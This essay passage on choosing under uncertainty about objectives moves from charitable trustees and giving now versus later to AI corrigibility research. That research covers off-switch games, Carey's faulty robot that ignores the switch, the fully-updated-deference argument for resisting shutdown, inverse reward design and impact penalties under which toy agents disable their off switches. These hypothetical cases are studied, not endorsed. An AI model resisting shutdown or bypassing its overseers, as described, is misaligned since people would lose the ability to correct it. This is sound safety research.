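The same sum of money can be worth much more to one person than to another. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, doubts that Rawls's theory would let every citizen fulfil their own conception of the good, and turns to Amartya Sen. Sen objects to Rawls's use of primary goods because people differ in what they can do with them. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need a larger income than others to get around equally well. Rawls leaves such cases aside by assuming that everyone's physical needs fall within the normal range.

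Objectives differ in the same way. So far, money that the trustees hold and spend later has achieved 8 for either purpose. Suppose instead that it can achieve 8 for A but only 3 for B, perhaps because B involves buying land whose price is rising quickly. The first three rows of the table assume that a letter is certain to come.

| Policy | If the founder meant A | If the founder meant B | Expected value | Largest regret |
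|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, equal rates | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Hold, poor rate for B | 8 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Hold, poor rate for A | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| All to A now | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Even split now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a poor rate for B, holding scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0, no better than committing to A at once. If there is any chance the letter will not come, holding is worse. Maximin trustees also reject holding, because its worst case of 3 is below the 5 that an even split guarantees. Trustees who follow minimax regret reject it too.

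A poor rate matters more when it affects the likelier purpose. If the money can still achieve 8 for A, averaging trustees should hold it as long as it can achieve more than 3 for B. If it can achieve 8 for B, they should hold it only if it can achieve more than about 4.7 for A. Maximin trustees should hold it only if it can achieve more than 5 for each purpose, whatever credences they might have had.

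Holding money is therefore partly a bet on the objectives that money serves well. A second resource with the opposite bias can offset this bias. Suppose land would later achieve 3 for A and 8 for B. If the trustees put half the fund in money and half in land, they can achieve 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 for whichever purpose the letter names. This guarantees more than the even split does, even though neither resource serves both purposes equally.

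### How holding can harm an objective

Money helps some objectives only if it is spent soon. Suppose B is to shelter people whose homes have flooded this winter. By the time a letter names B, the money is useless for it, so holding achieves 8 if the founder meant A and nothing if the founder meant B. Giving everything to A now achieves 10 if the founder meant A and nothing if the founder meant B. Holding therefore commits the money to A in effect, and achieves less than giving it to A now.

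Accumulation can also damage an objective directly. The Franciscans, a Catholic order devoted to poverty, argued for generations about whether they could own property. If the founder's purpose B was to support a community like theirs, building up an endowment in the community's name could harm it even if the trustees later gave the money away. Let h be the harm under B. With a certain letter and equal rates, holding is worth 8 − 0.4h, so averaging trustees should hold only if h is below 5. Maximin trustees should hold only if h is below 3. A cancer research fund that grows by investing in tobacco companies has a similar problem.

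Other people may also respond when someone accumulates resources. The idea of a game applies to many people who accumulate things, although Rawls observes that it does not really apply to his parties, who want as many primary goods as possible in absolute terms and do not care who has more. If two museums each save an extra £1 million to bid for the same painting, the price may simply rise by £1 million. A state that stockpiles weapons because it cannot predict its future needs may lead its neighbours to arm too. This does most harm if the state wants peace, and may leave it no worse off if it wants conquest. For the trustees, a large fund might tempt the founder's relatives to challenge the deed in court. If the trustees expect a challenge to consume a quarter of the money, holding it is no longer worthwhile, even if the letter is certain to arrive.

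Finally, the holder's aims may change before the money is spent. Henry Ford II left the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that the foundation had lost touch with the capitalism that had paid for it. A new board may simply prefer something else, without having learned anything new. The risk is probably greater for some objectives than for others. Someone saving to give money away at sixty is more likely to end up wanting a bigger house than someone saving for a bigger house is to end up giving the money away.

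When the trustees may not learn more, even a small risk of misuse can make holding the fund the worse choice. If there is a 50% chance that a letter will arrive, holding is worth 6.4 to them and committing to A is worth 6. They should therefore give the fund to A now if there is more than a one-in-sixteen chance that their successors will spend it on something useless for both purposes.

### Giving now or later

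Donors face these choices when they decide whether to give money now or invest it and give later. Some favour waiting because the money can earn returns and they may learn which causes are best. Others reply that good opportunities become scarcer, that the benefits of early gifts can also compound, and that donors who wait may never give.

The basic calculation is short. If investments return r a year, the cost of achieving the objective rises by g a year, and there is a yearly chance d that the money is lost to the objective, then each year of waiting multiplies what a gift achieves by

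(1 + r)(1 − d) / (1 + g)

Suppose r is 5 per cent and d is 2 per cent, and a gift today would achieve 10 for either A or B. If costs rise by 2 per cent a year for A and 8 per cent a year for B, the same money invested for twenty years would achieve about 11.9 for A but 3.8 for B. Whether to give now or later therefore depends on the objective, so a donor who is unsure of the objective cannot treat the invested fund as neutral.

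A donor certain of A would also wait in this case, because 11.9 is more than 10. Much of the argument for giving later similarly rests on returns and would also apply to someone with no doubt about the objective. The fact that many donors build up endowments is therefore weak evidence that they are hedging.

Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be lent to young tradesmen and allowed to grow for two centuries. By 1990 Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's more than $2 million, even after both had paid out money at the halfway point. But Franklin's original purpose had become harder to serve, because apprenticeship had declined and fewer young tradesmen qualified for the loans.

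Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the American retailer Sears, Roebuck, took the opposite view. He distrusted perpetual endowments and required his main fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. The fund helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the segregated South, and closed in 1948. Schools built decades later with a larger endowment would have come too late for pupils who needed them in the 1920s. Neither case shows which policy is better on average, since both are famous partly because of how they turned out.

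American lawmakers have also responded to the accumulation of charitable money. Since 1969, they have required private foundations to pay out a minimum each year, now about 5 per cent of their assets. Many American donors instead use donor-advised funds, which have no such minimum. A donor gives the money up irrevocably and takes the tax deduction at once, but can recommend later which charities should receive it. The money is less general than cash because donors can no longer spend it on themselves, which is an advantage for those who are unsure only about which cause is best.

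## Deferring to someone who knows the objective

So far the trustees have depended on a letter that may never come. If the founder is alive and they can ask at no cost, they can give the whole fund to the right purpose at once. That achieves 10, compared with 6 for committing to A and at most 8 for holding the money. An agent that serves someone else can often ask too, so its best response to doubt may be to defer, or to change little until it hears back, and neither requires gathering general resources.

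### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person's off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell the person what it plans to do and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

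Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |

This is a case of Good's theorem about free information, with the person's decision as the information. If U is the unknown value of the action, then

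E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

For waiting to be both the robot's best choice and good for the person, several things must hold:

- The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's utility, and its credences about that utility are sound.
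- The person knows what the action is worth and decides correctly.
- Asking costs nothing.
- The robot has no other way to learn what the person wants.

The person's decision must also depend on the action's value. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth 1 instead of 2, so the robot would have a reason to protect itself against lightning.

### A person who makes mistakes

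If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 if e is below 0.4. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. A robot 95 per cent sure the action is good should defer only to someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

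They also consider a person who errs less when more is at stake, and who lets an action of value U go ahead with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). If β is 5, this person makes the wrong decision about 12 per cent of the time when 10 units are at stake and 2 per cent of the time when 20 are. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

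Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person responding to the action's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose by waiting if the person overruled it at random, like the lightning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot achieves most when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Designers might want to make it as uncertain as possible so that it defers, but it would then achieve less. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, since an underconfident robot is worse at picking one to propose.

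Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the robot learn from the person's choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. They prove that the robot has a reason to defer to a person who sometimes errs only if it is uncertain about that person's utility. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. The robot has less reason to ask when asking itself reduces utility. In the example above, with a person who never errs, it should ask only if that reduction is less than 4.

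### When the right objective is missing from the set

Deference also depends on whether the robot's uncertainty set includes the right objectives. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it doesn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the kind of assistance game that the off-switch game is based on.) A robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one, whose value depends on a fact about the person's preferences, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error.

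| Action | If θ = 0 | If θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as a faulty robot values it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but it values the risky action above the safe one whichever value θ takes, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the robot.

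An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. An order to stop should be evidence that the action is harmful, but the action isn't harmful under any objective in the faulty robot's set. Similarly, trustees who are sure the founder meant A or B may misread every answer if the founder meant a third purpose.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys. This design is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the design fails if the faulty robot can find a route on which nobody can reach the switch. Carey argues that designers should rely on something like one small, verified shutdown module, because they are unlikely to get every candidate objective and every credence right.

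### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An agent may know facts that the person doesn't, even if the person knows the objective. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. The person knows their operating system version, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

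| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code at once and waits only when the code is new, because the person then knows that a request means new code. So an assistant should sometimes act without asking, even when it has exactly the right aim and the person never errs.

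If the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, the person could make every decision with full knowledge, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whichever side knows everything the other knows can safely decide alone. When neither side does, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, the person learns their exact version number instead of only its first digit. The average rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant, which always waited before, now runs one type of code without asking.

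The person gains from the assistant's independence in these examples. But someone who sees an assistant bypass them can't easily tell whether it has useful private information or the wrong objective.

### The problem of fully updated deference

The best-known objection to relying on uncertainty comes from *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. It considers an AI system that is unsure of its objective but believes people know the right one, or at least act in ways that reflect it. To illustrate, suppose the system gives equal credence to two objectives.

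| Option | Value under the right objective |
|---|---|
| Pursue a compromise between the objectives | 5 |
| Accept shutdown and let people pursue the right objective | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn the right objective by watching people, then pursue it | 10 |

If only the first two options were available, the system would accept shutdown, even though people are less capable than it is. The third option is better than both. Once the system has learned all it can, it will maximise its mean utility function, so any remaining doubt gives it no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off. Even if its learning is imperfect and a wrong guess achieves nothing, the system will prefer to stay on whenever it expects to guess right more than 70 per cent of the time.

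Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their model, noting that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn from that source, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the available sources of information as a condition for deference, alongside sound credences and a sufficiently rational person.

Arbital argues that one obvious repair, making the system believe it can't learn the objective by observation, would remove the system's reason to defer. The system defers because people's behaviour reflects the right objective, which means it can also learn the objective by watching them.

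Defenders of the approach have a better reply. If the system's set includes the right objective and its credences are sound, then staying on is better for people, who get 10 instead of 7. Resisting shutdown harms them only if the set or the credences are wrong, which is the problem Carey identified. This is correct, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where they do not trust the system's set or credences. Defenders can also say that complete learning is a long way off and that uncertainty will keep systems cautious until then. This is somewhat reassuring if the system learns slowly and cannot easily learn without people's help.

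*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states a more general result about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off switch. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the switch, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will press the switch itself. The theorem assumes that the agent has no intrinsic preference about how it influences the switch.

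Some recent designs therefore build deference in directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five aims in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The aims are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for disobedience. Nayebi proves that this agent always defers in a one-step game, and that over many steps the probability of a violation stays within a limit that depends on how accurately the agent has learned the five aims.

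Nayebi also proves that an agent can defer and still do harm on average, and that one can do good on average without deferring. To guarantee a benefit, the person must switch the agent off whenever they expect it to do harm, so the design relies on the person's vigilance.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is trying to maximise a human's utility, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps uncertainty about the objective, but also requires that the agent's preferences be allowed to have gaps and that some considerations be allowed to outrank any amount of others.

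### Treating a stated objective as evidence

Sometimes the person has already stated an objective and may have stated it badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the stated reward function as evidence about the true one. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment where they train the agent. By Bayes' rule,

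P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is high if an agent that followed the stated reward in training would score well under the true reward. The stated reward is therefore strong evidence about the true reward in situations that arose in training, but weak evidence about it in other situations.

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on maps with paths and grass, and the stated reward gives lava a value of 0 because the designer never thought of it. No training map contained lava, so the stated reward would have worked equally well in training whether the true value of crossing it was −10, 0 or 10. If the robot later meets lava, and crossing it would save 2 units of time, what should it do?

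If the three values are equally likely, they average 0, so a robot that maximises the average crosses the lava, just as it would if it took the stated reward literally. Under maximin it goes round, because crossing could be worth as little as −8. The caution comes from the planning rule, not from uncertainty alone. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore combined its inference with risk-averse planning. Its system avoided states whose value was very uncertain, which reduced both harmful side effects and the exploitation of errors in the reward.

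*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously. The agent can maximise its worst-case reward, either state by state or over a whole course of action, or it can compare each state's reward with that of a fixed reference point. The reference point gives the possible reward functions a common zero, which maximin needs. But whichever method the agent uses, it will also avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless or good.

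### Penalising any change in ability

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposed a method that needs no credences about the true objective. The agent pursues its stated reward R but pays a penalty for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could achieve under that goal after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent maximises

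R(s, a) − λ × [Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

The denominator puts the penalty on a standard scale, and λ sets its strength. The idea is that actions which damage the unknown correct goal will usually affect many other goals too. For instance, breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases.

Turner tested several versions in five small grid worlds. In one, an agent could reach its target quickly by pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. In another, it could reach the target only by disabling its off switch. An ordinary learning agent caused harm in three of the five worlds. An agent that used the penalty and planned nine steps ahead behaved well in all of them, although its auxiliary goals were random and as few as five goals were enough.

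Whether the penalty worked depended on what the agent compared its abilities with and how far ahead it looked. When the agent compared its abilities with what they would have been if it had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed. Looking only one step ahead also failed, because an agent that disables its off-switch now appears only slightly better off than one that could still disable it at the next step. With the discount factor Turner used, the penalty under an auxiliary goal of staying on was 1 when it should have been 250.

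These were toy problems with known rules. *Be Considerate* (2021) reports that the method later worked with a single auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a more complex environment. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjust the penalty's strength after each success or failure. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the violation rate stayed close to their target.

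### Why the advice on resources differs

An agent that maximises its ability to serve many goals and one that preserves this ability both consult a set of possible objectives, but they can reach opposite conclusions about money. Suppose there are four auxiliary goals, and an agent could achieve a value of 10 under any of them if it did nothing.

| Action | Achievable under each goal | Change in average ability | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
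|---|---|---|---|
| Gather resources | 15 | +5 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Use up resources | 5 | −5 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises its average ability gathers resources, whereas an agent with the penalty treats gathering them as no better than using them up. At Turner's usual setting of λ = 0.67, the penalised agent will gather or use up resources only if doing so adds more than 0.335 to its stated reward.

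Penalising gains in ability makes sense because the agent may be pursuing the wrong objective and may use what it gains to avoid correction. Uncertainty about the objective can't justify the penalty, because extra ability could only help an agent that was certain to learn the right objective and then follow it. In Turner's tests, staying on counted as a gain because an agent that has been switched off can achieve nothing. When Turner penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off switch.

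Whether an agent should gather resources therefore depends partly on who will correct it. Trustees who are certain to follow the founder's answer can reasonably raise more money while they wait for it. A founder who suspects the trustees will ignore the answer has reason to keep their fund small.

The penalty also discourages spending. In Turner's tests, when λ was above 1, the agent never reached the target to finish its task, because that would have ended its ability to pursue any other goal. Trustees who give away the whole fund also lose the ability to serve any other purpose, so a strong enough penalty would stop them from ever giving it to A or B.
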